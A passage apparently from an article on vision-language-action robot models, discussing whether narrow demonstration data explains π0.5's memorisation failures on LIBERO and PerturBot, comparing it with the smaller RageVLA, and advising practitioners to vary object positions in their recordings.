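RageVLA supports the objection. It has 0.21 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5, but does better because its training scenes vary. A version with an action network three times as large scored only one percentage point more. The real-robot test with a third object also supports the objection, since a modest change to the data fixed most of the problem in a model that was already large.

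But narrow demonstrations don't fully explain the memorisation. Pretraining was supposed to supply what such demonstrations lack, and in π0.5 it partly did, since the model's attention still follows a moved object. Fine-tuning on narrow data left this tracking too weak to control the arm. Models with different vision-language networks also behaved differently after training on identical demonstrations, and the data can't account for that difference.

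The failures also appear outside LIBERO. The layouts in the PerturBot experiment rarely repeated a combination of objects, but the fine-tuned π0.5 still went for the distractor in 68% of trials. Many people who adapt one of these models will have a few dozen recordings from one table, much like LIBERO's. They should move the objects between recordings and test the robot with the target in a position that doesn't appear in any of them.
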